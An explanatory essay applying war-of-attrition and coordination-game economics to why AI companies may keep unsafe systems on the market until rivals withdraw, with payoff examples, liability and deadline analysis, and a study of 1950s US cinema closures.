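# Why AI developers may delay withdrawing unsafe systems until rivals withdraw first

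## What withdrawing an AI system means, and why rivals matter

Withdrawing an AI system means taking away a system, or one of its functions, that customers or the public already have. A company that finds its system unsafe may still delay withdrawing it, because users can switch to a competitor's chatbot or coding tool within the hour. Economists have long studied this kind of waiting in other industries, especially shrinking ones where two firms remain and only one can make money.

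AI executives have described something similar. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in building bigger models if every other large AI company were willing to pause. Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* quotes him as answering, "I think so." He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the rest of the world agreed to some minimum standards.

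Hassabis also shared a stage that week with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good and would require coordination. Amodei replied that he preferred Hassabis's forecast of five to ten years until human-level AI to his own of one to two. He said that he could not simply slow down, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them was very hard to get. He was less worried about competition with Hassabis, which he was confident the two of them could work out.

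Two publications seem to have attributed a line from the session to the wrong speaker. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* credits Amodei with "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." So does *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an economic model of firms deciding when to stop developing a dangerous technology. The World Economic Forum's transcript, generated by speech-recognition software, attributes the line to Hassabis, as does the transcript in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). The discrepancy matters little because Amodei had already said that he wished for more time.

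If the two men meant what they said, they face a coordination problem in which each would stop if the others did, but neither wants to stop alone. Fudenberg and Koh read the remarks the same way. But as Nonzero points out, it is easy to say this when nobody expects the others to agree. Amodei has since written, in an essay of 30 November 2026 quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". The Davos remarks also concern building new models. Taking a product away from people who already use it is a different decision and needs its own terms.

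### Withdrawal, suspension, rollback and shelving

IBM made a plain withdrawal in June 2020, when it announced that it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition software. A suspension is a withdrawal that the company says is temporary. Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after a US government directive of 12 June 2026, as Siddiqui reports in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (2026). A rollback replaces the current version of a system with an earlier one. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 after an update made it excessively flattering.

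Shelving a system means cancelling its release before the public has had it, so it is not a withdrawal. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, covered in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, is an example. A restricted launch is not a withdrawal either. Google kept Gemini 4 Argon from the general public from the start, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In both cases, the public did not lose access to anything it had been using.

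A company can also withdraw a system in part. Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in late 2025 but kept it for adults. OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy for some weeks in 2023, during a dispute with the country's data protection authority, but left it running elsewhere. In 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people but kept the rest of the product running. Partial withdrawal appeals to companies because they lose only part of their income.

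Partial withdrawal requires a way to tell customers or functions apart. The directive to Anthropic covered only foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it saw no other way to be certain of complying.

### What a firm weighs

When deciding whether to withdraw an AI system, a firm that considers only its profits weighs the revenue the system brings in against the lawsuits, fines and settlements it may bring. The firm also counts the customers it would lose by withdrawing, since some will move to rivals and may never come back. Economists call this transfer business stealing. The firm leaves out any harm the system may do to people who have no practical way to make the firm pay.

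Firms worry about rivals in this way, and sometimes say so in documents where false statements carry legal penalties. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on Anthropic, quotes the prospectus the company filed in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public. Anthropic listed among the risks to investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue.

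Rivals also matter to the public, because a withdrawal protects nobody if every customer moves to an equally unsafe competitor. Anthropic made a similar argument about the June directive. Siddiqui reports its view that the flaw was minor and that competing models such as GPT-5.5 shared it. The argument is self-serving but may still be correct. It depends on whether the rival's system is as dangerous and how many customers would move to it, both of which an outsider would want to check.

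This made-up example combines the four quantities. Two firms run similar unsafe systems. Each takes in $10 million a month and spends $4 million on staff and computing, which it would save by withdrawing its system. Each system does $9 million of harm to other people every month. If one firm withdraws, all its customers go to the other, whose revenue and harm both double. The remaining firm has spare capacity, so its running cost stays at $4 million. A firm that has withdrawn earns nothing. The example does not yet specify how much of the harm each firm must pay for.

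### Three situations

Suppose first that each firm pays for only 2 of the 9. With both in the market, each earns 10 − 4 − 2 = 4. A firm alone in the market earns 20 − 4 − 4 = 12. Each cell below lists firm A's monthly profit, then firm B's.

| Unpaid harm | B stays | B withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays** | 4, 4 | 12, 0 |
| **A withdraws** | 0, 12 | 0, 0 |

Firms A and B each do better by staying, whatever the other does. Together they make profits of 8 a month, while people outside the firms bear 14 a month in uncompensated harm. A promise by B to leave would not help, since it would raise A's gain from staying from 4 to 12. An order removing only one firm would not help either, because its customers and the harm would move to the other. The remedy has to change what staying costs, through liability or fines, or remove both systems by law. If each firm had to pay for the full 9 in harm,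 it would lose 3 a month if the other stayed and 2 a month if the other left, so both would withdraw.

If partial liability makes each firm pay for 7 of the 9, each loses 1 a month while both operate (10 − 4 − 7), but a firm operating alone still earns 2 a month (20 − 4 − 14).

| War of attrition | B stays | B withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays** | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| **A withdraws** | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |

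A would leave today if it knew that B would never leave. But if A expects B to give up soon, it does better to accept some losses and take the market afterwards. B reasons in the same way about A. This is a war of attrition, in which each side loses by staying, gains if the other leaves first, and chooses when to give up. Staying costs a firm 1 a month, and a firm that outlasts its rival gets 2 a month more than it would have by leaving. How long the two hold out depends on both numbers, as calculated in the next section.

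In this example, a war of attrition arises when each firm pays for more than 6 but less than 8 of the harm. Both firms keep their systems running if they pay for less than 6, and both withdraw immediately if they pay for more than 8. If a legislature raises liability from 2 to 7, each firm therefore loses money while both unsafe systems are running, but neither is certain to withdraw on any particular day.

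Nothing in a war of attrition settles which firm leaves or when. A common deadline would settle it. So would a buyout, in which the remaining firm pays the departing firm 1 of the 2 it makes each month, and both do better than they did by waiting. But a buyout helps only the firms, because the remaining unsafe system takes on all the customers and does the same 18 of harm a month that the two systems did together. The remedies that would help the public are a deadline that binds both firms and liability high enough that even the last firm loses money.

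The situation that Hassabis and Amodei described needs a different example. In this one, withdrawing means rolling back to an older, safer version, so a firm that withdraws keeps most of its customers. The example ignores individual liability. As long as either firm runs the unsafe version, both face a shared risk, such as a scandal that leads governments to ban the whole class of product. This risk costs each firm 3 a month in expected losses. A firm that rolls back alone also loses 2 a month in revenue to its rival.

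| Coordination problem | B stays | B rolls back |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays** | 3, 3 | 5, 1 |
| **A rolls back** | 1, 5 | 6, 6 |

Here A wants to do whatever B does. If B stays, A earns 3 by staying and 1 by rolling back. If B rolls back, A earns 6 by rolling back too and 5 by staying. Both firms prefer that both roll back, but they may never get there if each doubts the other. They don't need fines to get there, but they do need a shared date and some way of seeing that the other has kept to it.

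The July 2026 petition "Pacing the Frontier" makes roughly this request about AI development. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories asked Washington to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools that the world could use to pace development later. Fortune (2026) notes that they did not ask any company to slow down at that point.

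Axios and Transformer both call the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, which is different from a coordination problem. If the revenue that a lone holdout takes from its rival rises from 2 to 4 in the example, the holdout earns 7, more than the 6 it would earn by rolling back too. Each firm would then keep the unsafe version even after seeing the other give it up, although both would still prefer that neither ran it. The example is a prisoner's dilemma when the revenue there is to take is larger than the common danger (3), and a coordination problem when it is smaller. The distinction matters because firms in a coordination problem would keep a joint agreement unprompted, while firms in a prisoner's dilemma would sign it and then break it unless it was enforced.

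Amodei's remarks at Davos reflect both kinds of problem. When discussing foreign adversaries, he asked for an enforceable agreement, which suggests a prisoner's dilemma. But he seemed to trust Hassabis and to see the problem between them as one of coordination.

Real firms do not publish their payoffs, but one can often find evidence of whether a firm would withdraw its system if it were sure that its rival would not withdraw, and whether it would withdraw if its rival had already done so.

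| Situation | Withdraws if the rival is sure to stay? | Withdraws if the rival has gone? | What would end the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid harm | No | No | Full liability, or an order to both firms |
| War of attrition | Yes | No | A common deadline, or losses even for the last firm |
| Coordination problem | No | Yes | Assurance that the rival is stopping too |

Firms in a prisoner's dilemma give the same two answers as firms that cause harm they don't pay for, but they would themselves welcome an enforceable agreement. A firm that answers yes to both questions withdraws.

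### How withdrawal differs from a race to release

Most writing about rivalry between AI companies concerns the race to build and release new models, and its conclusions need adjusting before they apply to withdrawal. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, and a firm that stops developing keeps selling what it has already built. A firm that withdraws an unsafe product loses the income from selling it, and the danger it hopes to end comes from the product's use.

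On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said these steps had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company's share price rose, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). The rise doesn't show that investors reward companies for withdrawing products, because Anthropic kept its existing products on sale and had released updated versions of Fable and Mythos only three weeks earlier. Tech Trenches, which puts the rise at about 7%, adds that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

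A company that withdraws a model already in service may also be contractually required to give notice or a refund to businesses that have built software on it. Those businesses will remember the withdrawal when they next choose a supplier, and any that leave may be hard to win back, even if the company can restore the system in an afternoon. Anything that deters withdrawal in this way is called an exit barrier.

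The evidence of harm also differs. Before a release, the company has test results and forecasts, about which reasonable people can disagree. Once the system is in use, there may be complaints, incident logs and legal claims from injured people. This evidence strengthens the case for withdrawal, because a firm that knew of the harm and kept the system in use is in a worse position in court. But it can also make the firm reluctant to withdraw the system, if the firm fears that plaintiffs will treat withdrawal as an admission of fault.

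Finally, a withdrawal is much easier to see than a pause in development. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its training run, as Tech Trenches complains, and nobody outside will see the run begin. When a public chatbot goes offline, its users and competitors know within minutes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms wait for one another because of the detection lag, the time between a firm's stopping and its rival's learning of it. That lag is close to zero for a complete withdrawal. A firm that keeps an unsafe product running can therefore seldom claim that it couldn't tell whether its rival had stopped, unless the rival made a quiet rollback or withdrew only a function that few people would miss.

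## The war of attrition: how long two firms wait for each other

The war of attrition began as a model of animal behaviour. *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) considers contests in which two animals display at each other, without fighting, until one gives way. The animal that continues longer wins the prize, such as a territory. Both animals lose time and energy until the contest ends, so how much the winner loses depends on how long the loser holds out.

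Maynard Smith wanted to know how long natural selection would lead an animal to persist in a contest. He concluded that the only stable behaviour is to give up at random, with the same chance of quitting in the next minute however long the contest has lasted. A fixed time would not be stable. If every animal gave up after exactly ten minutes, one that held on for eleven would win every contest. If they all held on until each had lost more than half the value of the prize by competing, they would do worse on average than an animal that gave up immediately. Maynard Smith found some support in a study of Siamese fighting fish, whose contests varied greatly in length and whose winners and losers behaved alike until near the end.

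On average, animals that behave this way gain nothing, because their losses from the contests cancel out the prizes. Maynard Smith measured the prize as the difference between winning and the loser's next best option, such as a territory elsewhere, so animals that gain nothing still do as well on average as they would with that option. A company that withdraws a chatbot can likewise put its staff and computing power to other uses, so outlasting a rival is worth less to a company with good alternatives.

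### Deriving the wait

Levin's lecture notes *Wars of Attrition* (2004) derive the waiting time for two competitors who know each other's position. Suppose firms A and B each run an unsafe system. While both stay in the market, each loses c a month. When one leaves, its losses stop and the other gains V, the total extra profit from having the market to itself.

Let B's exit rate be the probability per month that B, having stayed so far, now leaves. If A stays for a short time dt, it pays c × dt. The chance that B leaves in that time is B's exit rate × dt, and if B does leave, A gains V. A would certainly stay if the expected gain were larger than the cost, and would leave immediately if it were smaller. A is willing to do either only when the two are equal:

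c = V × (B's exit rate), so B's exit rate = c/V.

B faces the same choice, so A's exit rate is also c/V. The chance per month that either firm leaves is therefore 2c/V, and the mean wait until the first exit is V/(2c). This is an equilibrium, meaning neither firm could do better by changing its plan while the other kept to its own.

If V is $600 million and c is $10 million a month, each firm leaves with a probability of 1/60 a month, and the mean wait for the first exit is 30 months. About half of such contests would end within 21 months, but one in seven would last more than five years. By the time one firm leaves, each has lost $300 million on average, so their combined losses average $600 million, the full value of the prize.

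If c doubles to $20 million for both firms, the mean wait falls to 15 months. They still spend $600 million between them, because they lose money twice as fast for half as long. If V doubles as well, the mean wait returns to 30 months, because it depends only on the ratio of prize to cost.

It is reasonable to treat exit as random even if executives don't decide by chance, because A's departure may depend on a board vote or a legal opinion that B cannot predict. The exit rate never rises, however much the firms have lost, because that money is gone whether a firm stays or leaves, and after two years the firm faces the same choice as on the first day.

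### What liability does to the wait

Making firms pay for more of the harm they cause shortens the wait by raising the cost of staying and by reducing the prize, since the survivor also has to pay for the harm to its new customers. In the previous section's example, each system earned $10 million a month, cost $4 million to run and did $9 million of harm, and a firm left alone had twice the revenue and did twice the harm. Suppose a survivor has the market to itself for 12 months before newer products replace its system. All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

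| Harm each firm pays for (out of 9) | Monthly loss while both stay | Survivor's monthly profit | Prize over 12 months | Mean wait for the first exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 36 | 36 months |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 24 | 12 months |
| 7.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 12 | 4 months |

Small changes in liability therefore greatly change how long firms wait. If a legislature made firms pay for just enough harm that they lost money, they would still wait for years, but a little more liability would cut the wait to months.

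A deadline for withdrawing both systems also shortens the wait. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) allows the prize to change over time. Suppose that each firm pays for 7 of the harm, as in the middle row, and that a law will remove both systems in exactly 12 months. A firm gets 12 months alone in the market if its rival leaves today, but only one month if its rival leaves after 11 months. As this prize shrinks, each firm will stay only if the other is more likely to leave, so the exit rates rise. The first exit is then equally likely at any point in the year, and the mean wait falls from 12 months to six.

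All these figures cover only the first withdrawal. A shorter war saves the firms money, but it helps the public only if the departing firm's customers stop using such systems or move to something safer. Otherwise, the surviving firm takes over those customers and the harm continues.

### When one firm pays more than the other

Under the formula, strangely, raising one firm's cost makes its rival more likely to leave first. In the earlier example, the prize is $600 million and each firm's cost is $10 million a month. If a court ruling raises B's cost alone to $20 million, B is willing to stay only if A is twice as likely to leave as before. A's exit rate therefore has to rise to 20/600, or 1/30 a month, while B's stays at 10/600, or 1/60. The mean wait falls to 20 months, and A leaves first in two cases out of three.

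Levin gets the same result with unequal prizes. If one player values the prize at 5 and the other at 10, the player who values it less wins two-thirds of the time. Levin calls this odd, and Myatt calls it "quirky" in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (2005).

It would be unwise to base a policy on this result. A's own finances have not changed, so A has no new reason to leave. It was indifferent between staying and leaving, and the formula sets its exit rate at whatever level keeps B indifferent too. If B's costs doubled, most people would expect A to stay, and if B expected that as well, B ought to leave.

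### Why one firm might leave at once

The same model has equilibria without any waiting. If B is sure that A will never leave, B should leave now, and A should stay if it is sure that B will do so. Each firm is then doing the best it can, and neither wastes any money. Myatt points out that A's threat to stay forever costs it nothing, because A never has to carry it out. The roles could be reversed, so the model alone doesn't determine who leaves.

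Hendricks and colleagues worked out every equilibrium of the game in which the players know each other's payoffs. Besides the equilibria with an immediate exit, there can be a range of equilibria in which the players wait, which differ in how likely one player is to leave at the start. The 30-month wait is therefore one of many possible outcomes.

However, it makes no sense for a firm to plan to hold out for a year and then leave for certain. If B had such a plan and A knew of it, A would wait for the year to end, and B would bear 12 months of losses and still be the one to withdraw. B would do better to leave at once. The same applies to a start-up that has cash for 12 months and faces a rival with income from other products. If both firms know how much cash the start-up has left, it should withdraw immediately.

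Maynard Smith showed that a difference with no bearing on who would win a long contest can still settle it. When two young jumping spiders meet, the one that sees the other first advances and the other retreats. In an experiment with hamadryas baboons, a male that had spent 15 minutes with a female kept her when a second male arrived. When the experimenter repeated the test with another female and swapped the males' roles, the first male gave way. Firms could in principle do the same, perhaps by letting whichever entered the market first stay. But such a convention takes repeated encounters to form, and one seems unlikely here because companies rarely withdraw AI systems.

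Announcements don't solve the problem either. If the firm that announced the longer stay always won, every firm would announce that it would stay forever. A rival should therefore mostly discount a chief executive's promise never to withdraw a product, unless breaking the promise would be expensive.

### Private costs and rivals that never leave

Real firms don't know exactly what their rivals are losing. Fudenberg and Tirole (1986) built this uncertainty into the model in *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*. Each firm knows its own costs but not the other's, and there is some chance that a firm's costs are low enough to make staying forever its best choice, whatever its rival does. The longer the rival stays, the more pessimistic each firm becomes about outlasting it, since a rival with high costs would probably have left already. A firm whose own costs are high eventually gives up. Under these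 assumptions, the game has only one equilibrium.

An AI company might never withdraw because its system is safer than it looks, or because few injured people can sue it. Such a company would make money even in a shared market. Its rival can't see this directly and has to infer it from the company's refusal to withdraw.

*Estimating a War of Attrition* (Takahashi, 2013) extends this model to several firms and finds that they leave in order of their fixed costs, highest first. This is much closer to common sense than the result for unequal firms with known costs. The paper also estimates that rivalry delayed the closure of US cinemas in the 1950s by 2.7 years on average.

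Levin solves a simpler version in which the costs are equal but each firm knows only its own prize. In it, a firm with a larger prize always stays longer. Suppose that c is $10 million a month and that each firm's prize is equally likely to be anything from zero to M = $1,200 million. A firm whose prize is v then plans to stay for

T(v) = (M/c) × [−ln(1 − v/M) − v/M] months.

A firm with a prize of $300 million leaves after about four and a half months, one with $600 million after 23 months, and one with $900 million after 76 months. The first exit comes after 20 months on average. Only the ratio of prize to cost matters, so a firm with high costs behaves like one with a small prize.

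Private information alone doesn't guarantee this outcome. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, show that such games still have infinitely many equilibria, including some in which one player is much more aggressive than the other only because both expect it. They prove that adding a small chance of a player who never quits leaves a single equilibrium only if the possible prizes have an upper limit. They also report that Myatt has since obtained a single equilibrium for general distributions, which is hard to reconcile with their result. The disagreement hardly matters for firms, because every market has a finite value.

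The possibility of a rival that never leaves also removes much of the strangeness from the unequal case. Return to known prizes of $600 million, with A losing $10 million a month and B losing $20 million, and suppose that each firm has a 5% chance of being a type that never withdraws. Applying Levin's formula, B now leaves at the very start with a probability of 78%. If it doesn't, A is again the more likely of the two to leave in any given month, but B still leaves first in about 85% of cases overall. If the chance of a firm that never withdraws is 1%, B leaves at the start with a probability of 90%. (A firm may therefore want a reputation for stubbornness, which a later section takes up.)

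The longer a firm stays, the more likely it seems that it will never leave. An ordinary firm has no reason to stay once it is certain that its rival will never leave, so both firms must come to seem certain to stay at the same time. A's exit rate is twice B's, so without an early exit A would reach this point in 90 months and B in 180. The dates can coincide only if B has a large chance of leaving at the start. If B stays anyway, A must immediately consider it much more likely that B will never leave.

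In Myatt's model, the players' prizes are private, but everyone knows that one player's prize is likely to be larger. As the chance that a player is the kind who never quits shrinks towards zero, the player expected to have the smaller prize almost always leaves immediately, even if its prize is actually larger. Myatt concludes that the war of attrition cannot by itself explain long delays, though he allows that players may fight when they look nearly equal or when the chance of a player who never quits is more than negligible.

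If he is right, a long delay helps explain why the firms have not withdrawn their systems. Two AI companies of similar size with similar products could plausibly wait each other out. But if a small company and a much larger one both kept unsafe systems in service for a year, a war of attrition would be a poor explanation. More likely, both were making money because other people bore the harm, or the small company faced exit barriers such as long contracts.

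### Whether waiting survives when market conditions change

Economists also disagree about whether real waiting can occur between unequal firms that know everything about each other. *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information* (Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon, 2020) models two firms that can both see market conditions, which rise and fall at random. Each firm has a threshold, the level of market conditions at which it would leave even if it were sure its rival would stay forever. The firm with the better alternative use for its assets has the higher threshold, since it has less reason to endure a slump.

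The kind of waiting Levin derives requires both firms to be willing to leave under the same conditions. But each firm is willing to leave only when conditions are below its own threshold. If the thresholds differ even slightly, these requirements contradict each other. In the only remaining equilibria, one firm leaves when conditions reach its threshold and the other never leaves. Georgiadis and colleagues conclude that the waiting in the standard model is fragile.

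Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2022), in *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, call that conclusion "unwarranted". The earlier proof covers firms that leave at some rate across a range of conditions. Décamps and colleagues also consider a firm that leaves with some probability whenever conditions reach one exact level. In the equilibrium they construct, the firm with the worse alternative does this at its own threshold. The other firm stays in conditions that would have driven it out if it had no hope of outlasting its rival, and leaves only if they get even worse. In a later version of the paper, they attribute this delay to the weaker firm's hope that conditions will turn in its favour.

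Décamps and colleagues seem to be right that waiting is possible, since one valid example is enough to show it. Whether firms would behave this way is less clear, and the researchers acknowledge that their result adds to the number of equilibria instead of reducing it. Their theory predicts that the two firms' market values should move in opposite directions while both are holding out, but this would be hard to test for a company like Google, whose share price depends on much more than one AI product. The explanation for the delay still fits AI well enough, since a company losing money on an unsafe system may keep it on the market in the hope of a favourable court ruling or a technical fix.

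### More than two firms

Several companies sell similar chatbots, so a model of two firms may leave out something important. *The Generalized War of Attrition* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1999) considers a market with more firms than it can profitably support. Its results depend on whether a firm keeps losing money after it gives up.

If a firm's losses end when it leaves, the weakest firms leave immediately until only one firm too many remains. With five firms and room for two, two would leave at once and the remaining three would compete for the two places. A firm that is about to leave, with several others still due to follow it, knows that it can't win, so it gains nothing by staying longer. Its departure brings the next weakest firm closer to the same position, and this continues until one more exit would end the contest.

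If firms continue to bear the full losses after giving up, each one chooses a date to leave and keeps to it, regardless of how many rivals there are or when they leave. Bulow and Klemperer's example is companies promoting competing technical standards, all of which suffer until the industry settles on one. Levin's is a meeting that nobody may leave until enough people have volunteered for a committee. Volunteering early saves no time, because the volunteer still has to wait for the others.

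Levin also works through a case in which half the losses continue. The table applies his method to three firms in a market with room for one, using the same costs and range of prizes as the private-prize example.

| Share of losses that continues after leaving | Mean wait for the first exit | Mean further wait for the second exit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 months | 30 months |
| Half | 5 months | 30 months |
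| Almost none | Almost zero | 30 months |

The last two firms fight for equally long in each case. The continuing losses affect only how quickly the first firm goes.

AI companies face both kinds of loss. A company that withdraws a system stops paying to run it and stops adding to the injuries people can sue over. But it still bears the shared risk described earlier, since a scandal over a rival's system could also hurt sales of its future products. Where the main risk is ordinary product liability, withdrawal probably ends most of the loss, so the weakest of several companies should leave quickly. But a company that withdraws probably still faces most of the loss from a disaster that could discredit the whole industry.

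The standards case is still an imperfect fit, because there the losses end once enough firms have given up. The danger of an AI scandal lasts as long as any firm runs an unsafe system, and the last firm in a war of attrition keeps running one, so a firm that withdraws is still exposed. Suppose that, in the original two-firm example, $6 million of the $10 million monthly loss comes from this shared danger and continues after a firm withdraws. Withdrawing then saves only $4 million a month, and the mean wait rises from 30 months to 75. Shared danger therefore makes each firm slower to withdraw alone, even though it gives all of them a stronger reason to withdraw together.

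Firms can also benefit from other firms' restraint. Xu studies partnerships whose members stop contributing but still gain from the contributions of those who stay, as a country can when it leaves an environmental agreement. An AI company that drops an expensive safeguard could likewise keep benefiting from the public trust that more careful companies maintain.

### Where the model does not apply

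In a war of attrition, each firm loses money while both keep their products available, which rules out the unpaid-harm situation described earlier. An unsafe product's long stay on the market is therefore weak evidence of a war of attrition unless there are signs that the product is losing money, counting the lawsuits it is likely to bring.

The model also requires that a company gain when its rival leaves. The company gains little if the rival's customers stop using such products altogether, or if new firms quickly replace the rival. The model does not fit the coordination problem that Hassabis and Amodei seemed to describe, in which one firm's withdrawal encourages the other to follow.

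Most of these models also treat leaving as permanent, which is reasonable for a closed factory but less so for software. If B suspends a chatbot and can restore it next month, A gains only a month of extra profit, plus any customers it keeps. This smaller gain makes A less willing to bear losses while it waits. B also gives up less by leaving, provided its customers come back.

The firms in these models can only stay or leave, whereas an AI company can often repair its system, restrict who uses it or return to an earlier version. A company with a repair nearly ready has a good reason to accept a few months of losses, whatever its rival is doing. From outside, this can look just like a war of attrition. One way to tell the difference is to watch whether the company slows its repair after its rival withdraws. A company that was waiting for its rival would have less reason to hurry, while one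 that was only waiting for the repair would carry on as before.

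## US cinemas in the 1950s: excess capacity and who leaves first

Television took much of the audience from American cinemas in the 1950s. Fewer than one US household in ten owned a set in 1950, but almost nine in ten did by 1960. As Takahashi explains, nearly every cinema then had a single screen and mostly fixed costs, such as rent. An owner couldn't close half the building to suit a smaller audience, and so had to either stay open or close for good.

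Many counties therefore had excess capacity, meaning more seats than the cinemas could profitably fill. When one cinema closed, part of its audience went to the others, which sold more tickets at little extra cost. The owner who closed got none of that money. *Antitrust Policy for Declining Industries* (Coate and Kleit, 1989) describes the same problem in manufacturing. Closing a plant raises the price every remaining firm can charge, so each firm does best to keep its plant open until another firm has to close.

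Takahashi gives a more recent example from bookselling. The American chain Borders began losing money in 2006, as customers moved to online shops, but in 2009 it still had 511 superstores, only 17 fewer than in 2005. It went bankrupt in 2011. Analysts at Credit Suisse expected its main rival, Barnes & Noble, to pick up more than half the business from the shops Borders was closing. Borders could have hoped for a similar gain if Barnes & Noble had left the market first.

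### Why the larger firm gives up first

Many of the models in the previous section don't determine which firm leaves first, but a steady decline in demand can. In *Exit*, Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1985) find that when firms have the same cost per unit but different sizes, the larger firm leaves first. Their model assumes that a plant must either run at full capacity or shut down, that a firm can't return after leaving, and that demand will eventually be too low for any firm to be profitable.

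Suppose that a large firm has 6 units of capacity and a small firm has 3. Each unit costs 4 a year to keep running. The price after t years is

price = 20 − t − total capacity in use.

| Firms still open | Price | Profitable until |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 11 − t | year 7 |
| Large firm alone | 14 − t | year 10 |
| Small firm alone | 17 − t | year 13 |

Working backwards from near the end shows which firm leaves first. If both firms are still open in year 9, the large one will be gone by year 10, because after that it would lose money even without a rival. The small firm would lose 7.5 by staying open until then, but would make 13.5 on its own between years 10 and 13, so it will stay. The large firm can predict this, so it leaves in year 9 rather than bear another year of losses.

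If both are still open in year 8, the small firm knows that its rival will leave by year 9. It now has less to lose and more to gain by waiting, so it stays, and the large firm leaves in year 8. The same reasoning applies to year 7, when the losses would begin, so the large firm closes then and neither firm ever loses money.

If the large firm threatens to stay forever to make the small firm leave, the small firm shouldn't believe it, since everyone knows the large firm would want to close by year 10 anyway. Size is a disadvantage because the large firm adds more to the glut that pushes down the price. It also loses twice as much each year while both stay open.

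The large firm could outlast the small one if its costs were low enough, and big plants are often cheaper to run per unit. But in this example, its cost would have to fall below 1 per unit while the small firm's stayed at 4. At a cost of 2, half its rival's, the large firm would still leave first. Ghemawat and Nalebuff's numerical examples also suggest that a large firm may need a surprisingly big cost advantage to outlast a small one.

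### Staying too long while still making money

Neither firm makes a loss, but the large plant stays open longer than is best for their combined profit. A single owner of both plants could maximize profit by closing the large one in year 4. In that year the two plants together earn 27, and the small plant alone would also earn 27 because the price would rise by 6. In later years, the small plant would gain more profit from the closure than the large plant would lose.

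With separate owners, the large plant runs for three more years and makes money throughout, because the gain from closing it would go to the other firm. Over the life of the market, the two firms earn a total of 274.5, while a single owner could have earned 301.5.

This delay comes only from business stealing, not from a war of attrition. Wilson (2010), in *Free Exit And Social Inefficiency*, shows that business stealing is enough to keep too many firms in a market after demand has fallen, even if none of them hopes for better times. In Wilson's example, each firm can recover $1.50 of its investment by leaving. If firms are free to choose, nearly four remain, but fewer than two would be best for firms and customers taken together. (The model allows fractions of a firm.)

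Customers would be worse off with fewer firms because they would pay more. Wilson's total still favours fewer firms because the firms would gain more than the customers would lose. The total doesn't include harm to other people. Output in the example would fall by about 18%, so if each unit sold did some harm to outsiders, as an unsafe AI product might, the case for more withdrawals would be stronger.

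### Shrinking gradually, and a laboratory test

*The Devolution of Declining Industries* (Ghemawat and Nalebuff, 1990) finds that when firms can close part of their capacity instead of leaving outright, large firms shrink first, until they are the size of their smaller rivals. In the example above, the large firm would start cutting capacity in year 1 and be down to 3 units by year 7. After that, both firms would shrink together. A cut raises the price, and a large firm gains more from this because it has more left to sell. If it scraps one of its 6 units, it earns more on the other 5, whereas the small firm, scrapping one of its 3, would earn more on only 2.

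Erlei and Springmann (2006), in *Small is Successful!?*, tested both predictions at a German university, where participants played large and small firms for money. In the version where firms could only stay or leave, the large firm was predicted to leave in period 4 and the small one in period 11. The small firm left in the predicted period in 93.5% of cases and the large firm in 78%. Most of the remaining large firms stayed one or two periods longer, apparently hoping that the small firm would leave first.

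When firms in the laboratory experiment could shrink gradually, the large ones kept too much capacity at first, supplying an average of 13.7 units in the first period instead of the predicted 10. From the fifth period on, firms of both sizes stayed fairly close to the prediction. People in a laboratory therefore seem able to find these somewhat surprising strategies, at least when they know exactly how demand will fall and what their rival's costs are.

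A limit on borrowing can reverse the order of exit. In another version of the experiment, a small firm could accumulate losses of only 14 before it had to leave, while a large firm could accumulate 75. In theory, either firm could leave first under these limits. The small firm left in period 4 or 5 in 59% of cases.

Participants' earlier experience also mattered. The small firm lasted until period 11 in 59% of cases when they played this version first, but in only 15% when they had already played the basic version, in which the small firm has the advantage. Erlei and Springmann suggest that the players with large firms wanted to catch up. A cash limit could likewise make the start-up in the previous section leave first, even in a shrinking market where its small size would otherwise help it.

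### What happened to the cinemas

Takahashi's study covers 9,768 cinemas in 2,606 US counties that each had ten or fewer cinemas in 1949. It could date each closure roughly because an industry yearbook listed open cinemas. By 1955, 1,836 of them, nearly one in five, had closed. Television had by then reached 14% of households in some counties and 86% in others, which makes it easier to separate the effect of falling demand from the effect of rivalry.

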